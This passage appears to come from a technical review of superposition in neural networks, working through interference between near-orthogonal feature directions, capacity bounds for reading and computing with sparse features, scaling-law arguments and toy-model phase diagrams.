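Training might not find a good arrangement even if one exists. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) tested how well gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can reduce overlaps when that is its only goal. Guha started from random vectors and minimised a penalty dominated by the largest overlaps, using up to 32,000 vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions. For n vectors in m dimensions, the largest remaining overlap closely followed the formula √(1.29 ln(n/m)/m). This gives 0.025 for 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, compared with about 0.09 for random vectors. The algebraic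 construction would achieve 0.016, so gradient descent closed most of the gap.

The formula describes how well one optimisation procedure worked at the sizes Guha tried. Guha later uses it as an upper bound on how many directions a model can hold, but more are possible. For overlaps of up to 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 9,000 directions, and the construction has nearly a thousand times as many.

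Guha also argues that training packs a language model's token vectors more tightly than chance would allow, but the argument compares a fairly typical overlap in the model with the worst overlap among random vectors. For Llama 2 7B, Guha takes the mean overlap between token vectors plus two standard deviations, 0.0645, as the model's overlap limit. Only about 277 random vectors would fit in 4,096 dimensions with every overlap below that limit, yet the model has 32,000 tokens. The same measure for random vectors is 0.031, no matter how many there are, so the token vectors overlap about twice as much as random ones.

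There is also little reason to expect training to minimise the largest overlap. The linear version of the toy model's loss contains a sum of squared overlaps, weighted by importance, so one large overlap among billions of small ones adds little to the total. With a ReLU, negative overlaps increase the loss less than positive ones do. The Welch bound doesn't account for this difference or for which features occur together.

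If training mainly reduces the mean square, overlaps of about 1/√m in a trained model are weak evidence that training arranged the directions. Random starting weights already have such overlaps, and training can barely reduce their mean square when n is much larger than m. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in the toy networks of Cowsik and colleagues, where the pattern of overlaps resembles those of both an equiangular tight frame and a random matrix.

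Small overlaps between pairs can still add up to a lot of interference. The sum of a direction's squared overlaps with all the others, averaged over the directions, is at least n/m − 1, which is the minimum mean square multiplied by n − 1. This minimum is 1.5 for the pentagon, about 12 for 400 directions in 30 dimensions, and about 243 for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions. Each overlap can shrink as the number of dimensions grows, but the minimum sum depends only on the number of features per dimension.

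## How interference adds up when many features are active

When every direction vector has length one, the readout of feature i before the bias and the ReLU is

xᵢ + ηᵢ, with ηᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here ηᵢ is the interference, cᵢⱼ is the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ, and the sum runs over the other active features, each with its strength vⱼ.

### A few large terms or many small ones

In the pentagon network, the sum has at most four terms. At 90% sparsity, it is empty in 66% of inputs and has exactly one term in another 29%. If there is one term and feature i is inactive, an error occurs exactly when the overlap is positive, because the ReLU removes negative interference.

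In a wide network with many active features, the sum has many small terms. When n is much larger than m, the overlaps have a mean square of about 1/m, so each term has a mean square of about ⟨v²⟩/m, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over active features. If the signs of the terms are unrelated, the mean squares simply add up. With E active features, the variance of the interference is

σ² ≈ E⟨v²⟩/m

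Guo and colleagues use the same formula, with the exact minimum from the Welch bound in place of 1/m.

For example, if E = 100, m = 4,096 and the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2, then ⟨v²⟩ = 4/3. The interference has a variance of 0.033 and a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with an average signal of 1. One active feature would cause interference of about 0.018. A hundred cause only ten times as much, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If all the overlaps were positive, the total would be about 1.6, and the signal would be hard to make out.

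A sum of many small independent terms also tends towards a Gaussian (normal) distribution. A Gaussian has only two parameters, its mean and variance, so the exact arrangement of the directions affects the readout only through them.

The ReLU helps less here than in the pentagon. It still removes the negative interference in inactive features, which is about half of the total. But active features now receive interference too, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and the ReLU cannot correct a readout of 0.8 that should have been 1.

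### What a negative bias removes and what it costs

Suppose the network in the example stores 100,000 features. On a typical input, 99,900 of them are inactive, and without a bias about half of these would give a false positive reading. The squared errors from these false positives would add up to about 1,630. A network that always output zero would have a total squared error of 133, which is E⟨v²⟩.

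With a negative bias of three standard deviations, or −0.54, about 135 inactive features still give a false reading, more than the number of active features. But these readings average only 0.05, and their squared errors add up to 0.7.

The bias also subtracts 0.54 from every active feature. The 27% or so that are weaker than 0.54 mostly disappear. As in the pentagon, longer direction vectors partly make up for this. Here they multiply all the readouts by a common factor, which is best set to 1.48 in this example. A feature of strength 1 then reads 0.68 on average, and a feature of strength 2 reads 2.16.

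With this factor, the total squared error is 13.6, about a tenth of the error from always outputting zero. Active features account for 12.2 of it. Subtracting three standard deviations is close to the best choice. With the factor readjusted each time, subtracting two standard deviations gives a total error of 32, and subtracting three and a half gives 16.

### The Persian rug

Cowsik and colleagues tested whether large trained networks work like this. Their version of the toy model has equally important features and uses separate matrices for writing and reading, so the product M = W_out W_in replaces WᵀW. The diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ is the strength with which feature i reaches its own output, and the other entries in row i determine the interference that output receives. They trained each network until its average loss over 100 batches stopped falling.

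In the network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were close to 1.29 and the biases were close to −0.18, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise around zero. With 8,192 features, the variance of the interference was nearly the same for every output.

To check whether the interference was Gaussian, they computed a statistic based on the Lyapunov condition, a standard test of whether a few terms dominate a sum:

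Λ = maxᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Mᵢⱼ|³ / (Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼ²)^(3/2)

If a row has k equal overlaps and the rest are zero, its ratio Λ is 1/√k. An antipodal pair has one nonzero overlap per row, so Λ = 1. The pentagon has Λ = 0.61. In the trained networks, Λ fell towards zero as n grew. Among the smaller networks, only those trained at large p had low Λ.

This test counts all of a feature's overlaps, but only those with active features contribute to the interference on a given input. A Gaussian shape therefore also requires many active features. In these experiments, p stayed fixed as n grew, so E grew too. If a language model has about 50 active features per token no matter how many it stores, storing more features will not by itself make the interference more Gaussian.

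When the interference is Gaussian and all features are alike, three numbers determine the loss: the common diagonal entry a, the common bias b, and the standard deviation σ of the interference relative to the signal. Writing ν for this relative interference and u for the strength of an active feature, the average loss per feature is

L = (1 − p) ⟨ReLU(aν + b)²⟩ + p ⟨(u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²⟩

The first term comes from false signals in inactive features, and the second from errors in active ones. The input determines ν completely, but ν still has the same effect as random noise because each output is computed only from the sum u + ν, which isn't enough to separate the two.

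Training can set a and b freely, but σ has a lower limit. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, Cowsik and colleagues prove that

σ² ≥ ((4p − 3p²)/12)(n/m − 1)

For small p and n much larger than m, this is E/(3m), which agrees with the earlier formula because ⟨v²⟩ is now 1/3. The noise reaches the limit only if M is symmetric and its non-zero eigenvalues are all equal. Using separate directions for writing and reading therefore cannot reduce the noise below what a single set of directions achieves.

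They then built weights by hand that reach this limit. They started from a Hadamard matrix, an n × n table of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular, and kept m of its rows. Each column of the shortened table, divided by √m, is the direction of one feature. For 256 features in 40 dimensions, the matrix of overlaps has a fractal pattern. After they tuned a and b numerically, these networks had essentially the same loss as trained networks at the values of p and m/n they compared. The trained weights have no such pattern, so the detailed arrangement of the directions hardly affects the loss. In the five-feature network, by contrast, the arrangement largely determines which errors occur.

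This description also predicts how the loss depends on sparsity. When m/n is much smaller than p, the noise overwhelms the signal and the loss per feature is about p/3, roughly the loss of a network that always outputs zero. When p is much smaller than m/n, the loss falls to about p²n/m, up to a logarithmic factor.

No other activation function could do much better. Cowsik and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for any function that acts on each output separately, and for methods that select some outputs and set the rest to zero. Even a decoder given the exact set of active features would have noise in its estimates of their strengths. This is why active features account for most of the error in the example with 100,000 features.

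### Why the loss falls as 1/m

The same reasoning explains how the loss changes when a network gets wider and the data stay the same. Suppose every feature is represented and σ is small. Let the bias be −βσ, so it subtracts β standard deviations, and let a = 1 + δ be the factor that partly makes up for this subtraction.

Without noise, an active feature of strength v is read out as (1 + δ)v − βσ, so its error is δv − βσ. The best choice of δ reduces the mean square of this error to β²σ² Var(v)/⟨v²⟩, where Var(v) is the variance of the strengths. If all active features had the same strength, the factor 1 + δ could cancel the bias −βσ completely. Noise adds about σ² to the mean squared error of each active feature.

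For an inactive feature, the mean squared error is σ²F(β), where F(β) is the mean square of the amount by which a standard normal variable exceeds β, counting zero when it doesn't. The total loss is therefore

L ≈ σ² [ (n − E) F(β) + E (1 + β² Var(v)/⟨v²⟩) ]

The width m appears only in σ², so the best β is the same at every width. The loss is proportional to 1/m because σ² is.

Guo and colleagues, who give this derivation, also work out the limit in which n is very much larger than E. There β approaches √(2 ln(n/E)), and the total loss approaches

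L ≈ 2 Var(v) (E²/m) ln(n/E)

One factor of E counts the active features that receive noise, and the other counts the features that cause it. For the example with 100,000 features, this formula gives 11.2, reasonably close to the 13.6 found above. Doubling the width to 8,192 while keeping the bias at three standard deviations reduces the 13.6 to 6.4.

In the main runs, the loss fell roughly as 1/m once the networks were wide enough to represent every feature. It fell more slowly in narrower networks, because most of their loss came from features they left out.

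The law assumes that E stays fixed. If E and n both grow in proportion to m, as in the limit that Cowsik and colleagues study, σ does not shrink and the loss per active feature stays the same.

Liu, Liu and Gore had already derived the 1/m law by a simpler argument in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). If one feature is active, the squared error it causes in another is proportional to their squared overlap, which is about 1/m. They trained toy networks with 10,240 features and pushed the lengths of the direction vectors towards one, so that nearly every feature was represented. The loss fell approximately as 1/m whether the features' firing probabilities declined exponentially, linearly or as a power law. They also compared the law with the losses of real language models.

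They found, however, that the loss was roughly proportional to E, probably because their networks had few active features. Guo and colleagues found something closer to E². With 1,000 features and firing probabilities proportional to 1/i, as in this experiment, E cannot exceed about 7.5. When features are mostly active one at a time, each causes its own errors and the total grows in proportion to E. The extra factor of E appears when many active features interfere with one another.

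### Bounds without the Gaussian assumption

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on the loss without assuming Gaussian interference. The network it studies computes x′ = φ(WᵀWx), where φ raises each entry to an odd power q. It has no bias, and features are as likely to be negative as positive. The power function suppresses interference much as a bias and a ReLU do. With q = 3, a false signal of 0.1 becomes 0.001, while a signal of 1 remains 1.

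They ask how far such a network can reduce the total squared error below that of always outputting zero. With perpendicular directions the network stores at most m features, each active with probability p, so the reduction is of order pm. A linear network can do no better. With superposition and more than m^q features, the best possible reduction lies between constant multiples of

min(p m^q, m p^(1/q)) and min(p m^q, m)

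The upper bound of order m requires the strengths to have a suitably regular distribution, such as a Gaussian.

When p is below m^(−q), both expressions equal p m^q. Up to a constant, the network then does as well as if it stored m^q features without interference. For q = 3 and m = 10, this means 1,000 features instead of 10. The upper bound holds because raising a dot product in m dimensions to the power q gives a dot product in m^q dimensions, so the network can do no better than a linear readout from that larger space. The proof of the lower bound uses an algebraic construction of m^q directions whose overlaps are all at most a constant times 1/√m.

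This result covers only very sparse data. If p is below m^(−q), a network that stores m^q features has on average less than one of them active at a time. For larger p the bounds differ, and numerical experiments with 6,000 features and widths of 10 and 15 did not settle which bound is closer to the true value. The upper bound of order m also applies when many features are active, and its proof works for any activation function. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds arrangements as structured as the one in their proof.

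### Unequal and dependent features

Real features differ in how often they occur. Guo and colleagues trained networks in which the firing probability of feature i was proportional to i^(−0.2), so the most common of 10,000 features fired about five times as often as the average one. The common features took up a larger share of the space. If feature i has a share hᵢ, and the shares add up to m, its squared overlaps add up to about 1/hᵢ − 1. Common features therefore receive less noise, and they also have shorter vectors and weaker biases, so a single set of values for a, b and σ cannot describe the whole network. The network's loss is also lower than that of a network with the same E and equally common features, which the formula for identical features does not predict.

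Liu and colleagues found that the 1/m law held approximately even when features fired with unequal probabilities, as long as those probabilities fell no faster than about 1/i^1.5, where i is the feature's frequency rank. With a steeper decline, rare features with large overlaps dominated the loss, and the loss fell faster than 1/m.

Adding up the mean squares also works only if features are active independently. If they are not, the variance gains a term cᵢⱼcᵢₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) for every pair of interfering features. Guo and colleagues tested a simple form of dependence in which the number of active features varies more than it would by chance, but every set of a given size is equally likely. With an average of 20 active features, they raised the variance of that number from about 20, its value for independent features, to as much as 200. The loss of networks that represented every feature rose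 with this variance, at first roughly in proportion.

The reason is that a fixed bias cannot suit inputs with different numbers of active features. Suppose that in the example with 100,000 features, half of the inputs have 50 active features and the other half have 150. The average is still 100, but a bias that subtracts 0.54 now lets through more than two and a half times as many false readings as when every input has 100, and nearly all of them occur on the inputs with 150. These experiments do not cover particular features that tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that interference between such features can even reinforce the signal.

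### Where the Gaussian tails are wrong

Even with identical, independent features, the interference in trained networks is not exactly Gaussian. Guo and colleagues trained networks whose direction vectors all had the same length, and reconstructed the interference from the measured overlaps. Its variance was at the theoretical minimum, so training could lower the loss further only by changing the shape of the distribution. In wider networks, large positive values were rarer than in a Gaussian. Only those values get past the bias and the ReLU, so the Gaussian formula slightly overestimates the loss. When Guo and colleagues used the measured distribution instead, the predicted loss matched the loss of the trained networks.

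The asymmetry is a much weaker form of the preference for negative interference that produces antipodal pairs in small networks. It depended mainly on the ratio of dimensions to features (m/n) and disappeared as that ratio approached zero, so it should be small in a language model with many more features than dimensions.

For random directions, by contrast, a Gaussian underestimates how often extreme interference occurs. With 100 independent features active on average, the standard correction for a finite number of terms gives interference beyond three standard deviations about 13% more often than a Gaussian does, and interference beyond four about 50% more often.

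A bound proved by Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows how the largest overlap affects the tails. They assume that every active feature has strength 1. For unit vectors that form a tight frame, with a largest overlap of μ, the probability that the interference differs from its mean by at least t is at most

2 exp(−(t²/2) / (E/m + μt/3))

For small t, the variance E/m dominates the denominator, so the bound falls off like a Gaussian. For large t, the term with μ dominates, and the bound falls more slowly. With E = 100 and m = 4,096, the two terms are equal at t = 0.67 (4.3 standard deviations) if μ is 0.11, the largest overlap among a million random directions. If μ is 1/64, as in the best arrangement, they are equal at 30 standard deviations.

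A single large overlap can distort a feature's readout in a way that is hard to detect from the variance or the Lyapunov ratio. Suppose one of the 100,000 features has an overlap of 0.5 with another feature that fires on one input in 1,000. This overlap adds only about 1% to the variance of the first feature's interference and raises its Lyapunov ratio from about 0.005 to 0.006. But whenever the other feature fires, it adds an average of 0.5 to the first feature's readout, nearly three standard deviations of the ordinary noise.

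## How many features can be stored, read and computed with

Exponentially many near-orthogonal directions fit in m dimensions, but a network cannot necessarily use that many features. Using them requires identifying the active ones from the vector, and the difficulty of this depends mainly on k, the number active at once. A powerful algorithm can handle more active features than a one-step readout can, and computing with the features allows fewer still. Discussions of superposition often conflate these four capacities.

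### Recovery by any algorithm

In compressed sensing, an algorithm knows the directions W and has to find the sparse list x from the vector h = Wx. This requires a width of order k log(n/k). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) recounts that this width is also enough, with suitable directions, to recover exactly every list with at most k non-zero entries. From all the lists that would produce h, the algorithm picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value.

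The constant in this bound depends on the guarantee. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an older result that puts it at about 2 for random directions, no noise and typical lists without negative entries. The required width is then about 2k ln(n/k). With 100,000 features and m = 4,096, this allows about 365 active features, or one for every 11 dimensions.

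A network could avoid the logarithm if it did not simply add up feature directions. Li and colleagues describe a code that numbers the features from 1 to n, multiplies together (y − l)² for every active feature l, and stores the coefficients of the resulting polynomial. If features 3 and 7 are active, the polynomial is y⁴ − 20y³ + 142y² − 420y + 441, and the numbers −20, 142, −420 and 441 identify the pair. The code uses two numbers per active feature, so 4,096 dimensions could hold 2,048 active features, however many features there are in total. But it needs extreme precision, because with 50 active features out of 100,000, the last coefficient can have about 500 digits.

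Solving m = 2k ln(n/k) for n gives n = k exp(m/(2k)), or about 3 × 10¹⁹ features for k = 50 and m = 4,096. This count grows exponentially with m because k is fixed. The linear count that Elhage and colleagues give comes from the same bound when p, the probability that a feature is active, is fixed instead, so that k = pn grows with n. With p = 0.0005, 4,096 dimensions allow about 540,000 features, of which 270 are active on average.

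Elhage and colleagues considered the linear count good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition, but noted that the bound still allows much more superposition as p falls.

### One-step readout of typical inputs

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the toy model's readout, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with features that are either absent or at strength 1. They require the output to be positive for exactly the active features. Excluding weak features makes this possible, because no readout of this kind can distinguish an arbitrarily weak feature from interference.

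For unit vectors in random directions, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/m). The largest false reading among the n − k inactive features is typically about √(2 ln(n − k)) standard deviations above zero. The lowest reading among the k active features is about √(2 ln k) standard deviations below one. A single bias can separate the two groups if these distances add up to less than one, which requires

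m > k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

Li and colleagues prove that this is a sharp threshold in the limit where k and n/k both grow. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is about 68 active features. At finite sizes, the change from success to failure is gradual. With 50 active features, a Gaussian estimate is that all 100,000 outputs are correct on about 99% of inputs.

The limits that researchers have proved for networks of a given size are lower. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that for unit vectors that form a tight frame, all outputs are correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

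E ≤ m (1/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − μ/6)

where μ is the largest overlap. If μ is small enough, E can therefore be of order m/log n. About 100,000 directions from the algebraic construction described earlier, with overlaps of at most 1/64, satisfy this for E up to 19 if δ is 1%. The largest overlap among 100,000 random directions is about 0.1, which makes the right-hand side negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them.

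A later result covers random directions. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a fixed set of k active features with strengths of any size up to 1. Without other noise, every readout is within ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

An error below 1/2 is enough to tell strength 1 from strength 0. With δ at 1%, the formula then guarantees success for 30 active features in 4,096 dimensions. If the error must stay below 0.1, it guarantees success for only one.

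Vompa also simulated random directions in 64 to 512 dimensions, with up to 4,096 features and 40,000 trials per setting. A Gaussian approximation predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare, which supports the estimate of 50 above.

The guarantee requires that the set of active features does not depend on the directions. Vompa says networks typically meet this condition, but the directions a network learns in training depend on which features occur together. This could produce less or more interference than would occur by chance.

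### One-step readout of every input

A guarantee for every input has to cover the worst possible set of active features. With k features active, interference typically grows as √k, but in the worst case their overlaps with a readout all have the same sign, and the interference grows as k.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an exact test for whether a set of unit vectors allows correct readout of every input with up to k active features. For each feature, the sum of its k largest positive overlaps and the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps must be less than one. The bias has to fit between the feature's highest possible reading while inactive, which the positive overlaps produce, and its lowest possible reading while active, which the negative overlaps produce.

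For an equiangular tight frame with n much larger than m, the largest k that passes the test is close to √m/2. For the algebraic construction in 4,096 dimensions, the same test guarantees that 32 active features are safe, out of up to 8.4 million.

Random directions do worse. With 100,000 of them in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* guarantees three active features and rules out more than 215, both with probability at least 90%. A direct estimate using the test gives about seven active features.

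The gap between m/log n and √m at this width therefore depends heavily on how the directions are arranged. With carefully arranged directions, the limit is 32 active features for every input and about 50 for 99% of inputs. With random directions, the limit for every input drops to seven, while the limit for 99% of inputs is still about 50. The gap widens as m increases, because the limit for 99% of inputs grows almost in proportion to m, while the limit for every input grows only as √m.

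### What separate reading directions can do

The toy model reads each feature along the same direction it uses to write it. Garg and colleagues allow a feature's reading vector to differ from its writing direction, and ask how large m must be for every readout to be within ε of the true value whenever at most k features are active. They call this property linear accessibility, and distinguish it from linear representation, which requires only that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions. Elhage and colleagues had treated linear accessibility as a consequence of linear representation.

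Garg and colleagues prove that, for fixed ε, a width m of order k² log n is enough and a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. Non-linear algorithms need only a width of order k log(n/k). For fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with m, but m must grow roughly as k², even with the best reading vectors.

The proof of the upper bound uses random directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k, so any k overlaps add up to less than ε. The proof of the lower bound uses the n × n matrix of overlaps between reading vectors and feature directions. This matrix has rank at most m, but a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere is known to have high rank. If m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features must contain a pair with an overlap above ε/k. It follows by counting that some reading vector overlaps this much with 2k features.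 At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so activating those k features together causes a readout error of more than ε.

The upper bound, 4k² ln(n)/ε², has an explicit constant. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees errors below 1/2 with up to four active features, but doesn't guarantee errors below 0.1 even with one. The lower bound contains a constant that the proof doesn't specify, so it can't be evaluated for a particular width. If the constant were 1, the bound would rule out more than about 50 active features for errors below 1/2.

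Adding a bias and a ReLU does not remove the quadratic growth. Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to any increasing activation function when features are either on or off. A network can avoid this bound only by decoding in several steps or by accepting errors on some inputs. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoding algorithms, so decoding in several steps is at least possible.

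With separate reading vectors, features can also be far from orthogonal without interfering. Interference depends only on the overlap between a feature's reading vector and the directions of other features. Garg and colleagues start with near-orthogonal directions, then add one long vector to every feature direction and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every reading vector. If both added vectors have length 3, the cosine similarity between any two feature directions is about 0.9, yet the features stay readable. Their construction needs 256 times the width. When all vectors have to be close to length one, accurate readout again requires near-orthogonal features. High cosine similarity between two feature directions in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the features interfere, unless the model reads each feature along the same direction it was written in.

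The table collects the limits on k for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions.

| Decoder and inputs | Directions | Active features | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm, typical inputs | Random | about 365 | Formula for the large limit |
| One-step readout, 99% of inputs | Random | about 50 | Gaussian estimate (30 proved) |
| One-step readout, every input | Algebraic construction | 32 | Proved |
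| One-step readout, every input | Random | about 7 | Estimate (3 proved) |

The sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B had either 50 or about 150 active entries per token, depending on the training method. If all features had the same strength, 50 would be about the most a one-step readout could detect without error, and 150 would be well beyond that limit. Both numbers are still compatible with superposition, since the network with 100 active features in the earlier example made false readings on every input but had only a tenth of the error of a network that always outputs zero.

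### Computing the absolute value

Reading features back is only useful if later layers do something with them. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can compute with more features than it has neurons. They trained it to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, using 40 hidden neurons:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Active features had values between −1 and 1, and feature i had importance 0.8^i. Computing the absolute value of one feature takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without sharing neurons between features.

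When p was 0.3 or higher, each neuron served one feature. At p = 0.03, a few neurons served many of the less important features, and at p = 0.001 every neuron served many features.

Some of the shared neurons weighted their features unequally. In a simplified version, a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2) and sends its output to feature 1 with weight 1/2 and to feature 2 with weight 2. If only feature 2 is active, at −1, its output is correctly 1 and the output of feature 1 is wrong by only 0.25. If only feature 1 is active, at 1, its output is correct, but the output of feature 2 would be 4 when it should be 0. A second neuron prevents this by subtracting a large amount from feature 2 whenever feature 1 is positive, which makes the total negative, so the final ReLU sets it to zero.

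The experiment shows that training can find such solutions, but its setup is far from that of a language model. Every neuron served many features only when p = 0.001, which makes E = 0.1, so the network rarely received two active features at once. Each feature also had its own input line, whereas a layer in a language model has to compute from a vector in which the features are already in superposition.

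### Many units reading one vector

Later theory mostly studies a different task, detecting which pairs of features are active together. This means computing the logical AND of every pair. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gave a construction in which each neuron receives a random selection of features and fires only if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons that receive both features i and j shows whether both are active. For n features, n^(2/3) neurons are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to handle all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, even if the input features are in superposition.

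*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that a network with m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features, because its weights can't specify more. For m = 4,096, m²/ln(m) is about 2 million, but the bound's constant factor is unknown. A layer can therefore compute only polynomially many features, even though a vector can store exponentially many for a fixed k.

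Li and colleagues ask how wide the stored vector must be if every pair of features has its own output unit. The unit for features i and j reads along Wᵢ + Wⱼ. Without interference, it reads 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two are active, so a threshold of 1.5 detects when both are. The interference has a standard deviation of about √(2k/m), where k is the number of active features and m is the width of the vector. A single unit is therefore reliable if m is much larger than k, however many features are stored.

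But 100,000 features form 5 billion pairs. With 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a unit with one active feature wrongly crosses the threshold about once in 1,400 inputs. About 5 million units have one active feature on each input, so about 3,600 of them give a false positive, while only 1,225 pairs are active. Fewer than one output in a million is wrong, but most of the pairs that the layer marks as active are not. To make every output correct, the layer must be wide enough that even the unit with the most interference among those 5 million stays below the threshold, which is why the required width depends on log n.

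Moving the threshold helps because units with one active feature vastly outnumber those with two. In this example, raising it from 1.5 to 1.6 cuts the false positives to about 350, at the cost of missing about seven real pairs. With the best threshold, Li and colleagues prove that the width at which all outputs become correct on typical inputs is

m ≈ k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

This allows about 26 of 100,000 features to be active at once in 4,096 dimensions, compared with 68 by the matching formula for reading single features. The difference shrinks as n becomes very large compared with k, and in the limit detecting pairs needs no more width than reading single features.

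In a simulation with k = 1,024 and n = k⁴, the network was correct on 3,984 of 4,096 inputs at a width 35% above the finite-size version of this threshold. With the threshold of 1.5, it was correct on two inputs.

Errors in different units tend to occur together, because every unit that involves feature i uses the same reading of it. If that reading is unusually high, many units fail at once, so the average number of errors can be large even when almost every input has none. In the most extreme simulation, with n = k⁶⁴, all 4,096 inputs were error-free, but the calculated average was 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per input. Keeping the average near zero can take up to twice the width needed to make typical inputs error-free.

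These formulas also assume that the vector contains only the features being read, but a residual stream contains much else. Li and colleagues show that independent, unread content adds to the interference but not to the logarithms. If the features being read make up a quarter of the total activity, the required width is four times as large.

Their calculation doesn't limit the number of output units, but a real layer does not have 5 billion of them. Garg and colleagues similarly point out that if the next layer has 10,000 neurons, it makes only 10,000 readouts, however many features the vector holds. A layer presumably combines features directly, without first extracting each one.

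### Errors across layers

If each unit outputs exactly 0 or 1, interference too small to push a unit across its threshold does not change the output, so small errors don't build up from layer to layer. For such layers, Li and colleagues give a sufficient width proportional to K ln Q, where K is the largest number of features active in the stream and Q is the total number of readouts in all layers. Going from 5 billion readouts in one layer to 500 billion in 100 layers raises the logarithm from 22 to 27 and increases this width by only about a fifth.

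The growth of K is a bigger problem. Fifty active features form 1,225 active pairs, and writing all of them into the stream would raise K from 50 to 1,275. A network that computes in superposition over many layers must either write only the few results that later layers use or erase old ones.

When outputs are graded, errors carry forward from layer to layer. A feature of strength 1 that is read as 0.8 reaches the next layer as 0.8. If 64 layers each read the feature and wrote a new copy, with independent errors, the typical error would be eight times that of one layer. A transformer can avoid most of this buildup because a feature written to the residual stream stays there without being copied. For networks that must pass everything through each layer, Hänni and colleagues designed extra layers that correct errors. With these, a network of width m can imitate deep, sparse logical circuits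 of width about m^1.5, up to logarithmic factors.

The last figure is about 260,000 for m = 4,096, ignoring unspecified constants and logarithmic factors. It also assumes weights designed by hand, and gradient descent might not find similar ones.

### The argument from scaling laws

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that superposition cannot be a complete theory of how models represent features if features are universal, meaning that two models with the same training data and the same loss learn the same features. The argument starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss depends on its size and training data. For a fixed number of parameters, a transformer's loss depends only weakly on whether the model is wide and shallow or narrow and deep.

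A model A with 64 layers of width 4,096 and a model B with 16 layers of width 8,192 have about the same number of parameters, since that number is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the width squared. They should therefore have about the same loss. If they learn the same 4.2 million features and divide them evenly among their layers, A has about 65,500 features per layer and B has about 262,000, which is 16 features per dimension in A and 32 in B. Katta argues from the compressed-sensing bound that the number of features per dimension is determined by how rare the features are. Rarity is a property of the data, which is the same for both models, so their numbers of features per dimension cannot differ.

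This last step treats an upper limit as an equality, but a model can have fewer features per dimension than the bound allows. If each feature is active with probability p = 0.0005, the formula above allows about 130 features per dimension, and both models have far fewer.

The doubled density does make the variance of the interference twice as large in B, where an average of 131 features are active per layer, compared with 33 in A. The Gaussian estimate implies that an error-free one-step readout would be possible in A but not in B. One could therefore revise the argument to predict a higher loss in B, but the difference might be too small to notice.

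Dividing the features among the layers is also doubtful, because a feature written early can remain in the residual stream to the end. If every feature did, B would have half as many features per dimension as A, the opposite of what the argument requires. The actual ratio is presumably somewhere in between, since some features matter only to a few layers.

This strict form of universality is also a strong assumption. Very rare features contribute little to the loss, so two models could have nearly equal losses and still differ in many of their rare features.

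Katta observes that performance follows the number of parameters, while storage at a fixed p grows only with the number of dimensions. One proposed remedy is a new form of compression in which the number of features grows with m². With ordinary superposition, the limit that Adler and Shavit proved for computation already grows almost that fast, as m²/log m. Summed over layers, this quantity is nearly proportional to the number of parameters and differs by only about 8% between A and B. If the number of features a model can compute limits its performance more than the number it can store, we would expect equal losses at equal parameter counts. This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain the scaling laws, because nobody has shown that language models come close to that limit.

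## Phase diagrams in one dimension and in thousands

Training only lowers the average error, so a layer's capacity does not determine which features a trained network stores. The network may drop features that it could have read correctly, or store more than it can read without mistakes. A phase diagram shows which solution has the lowest loss under each combination of conditions, just as a phase diagram in physics shows whether water is ice, liquid or steam at each temperature and pressure.

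### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues drew their first diagram for two features in one dimension. The first feature has importance 1. One axis is the importance I of the second, "extra" feature, from 0.1 to 10, and the other is the probability p that each feature fires, from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The networks either dropped the extra feature, stored it opposite the first as an antipodal pair, or gave it the dimension and dropped the first.

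With importance I for the extra feature, and a bias that outputs the average of a dropped feature, the loss formulas given earlier become

drop the extra feature: I(p/3 − p²/4)

drop the first feature: p/3 − p²/4

antipodal pair: (1 + I)p²/6

For I up to 1, the pair has the lowest loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). This limit is 0.57 for equally important features and 0.16 when the extra feature is a tenth as important. The two features play symmetrical roles, so the limit is also 0.16 when the extra feature is ten times as important.

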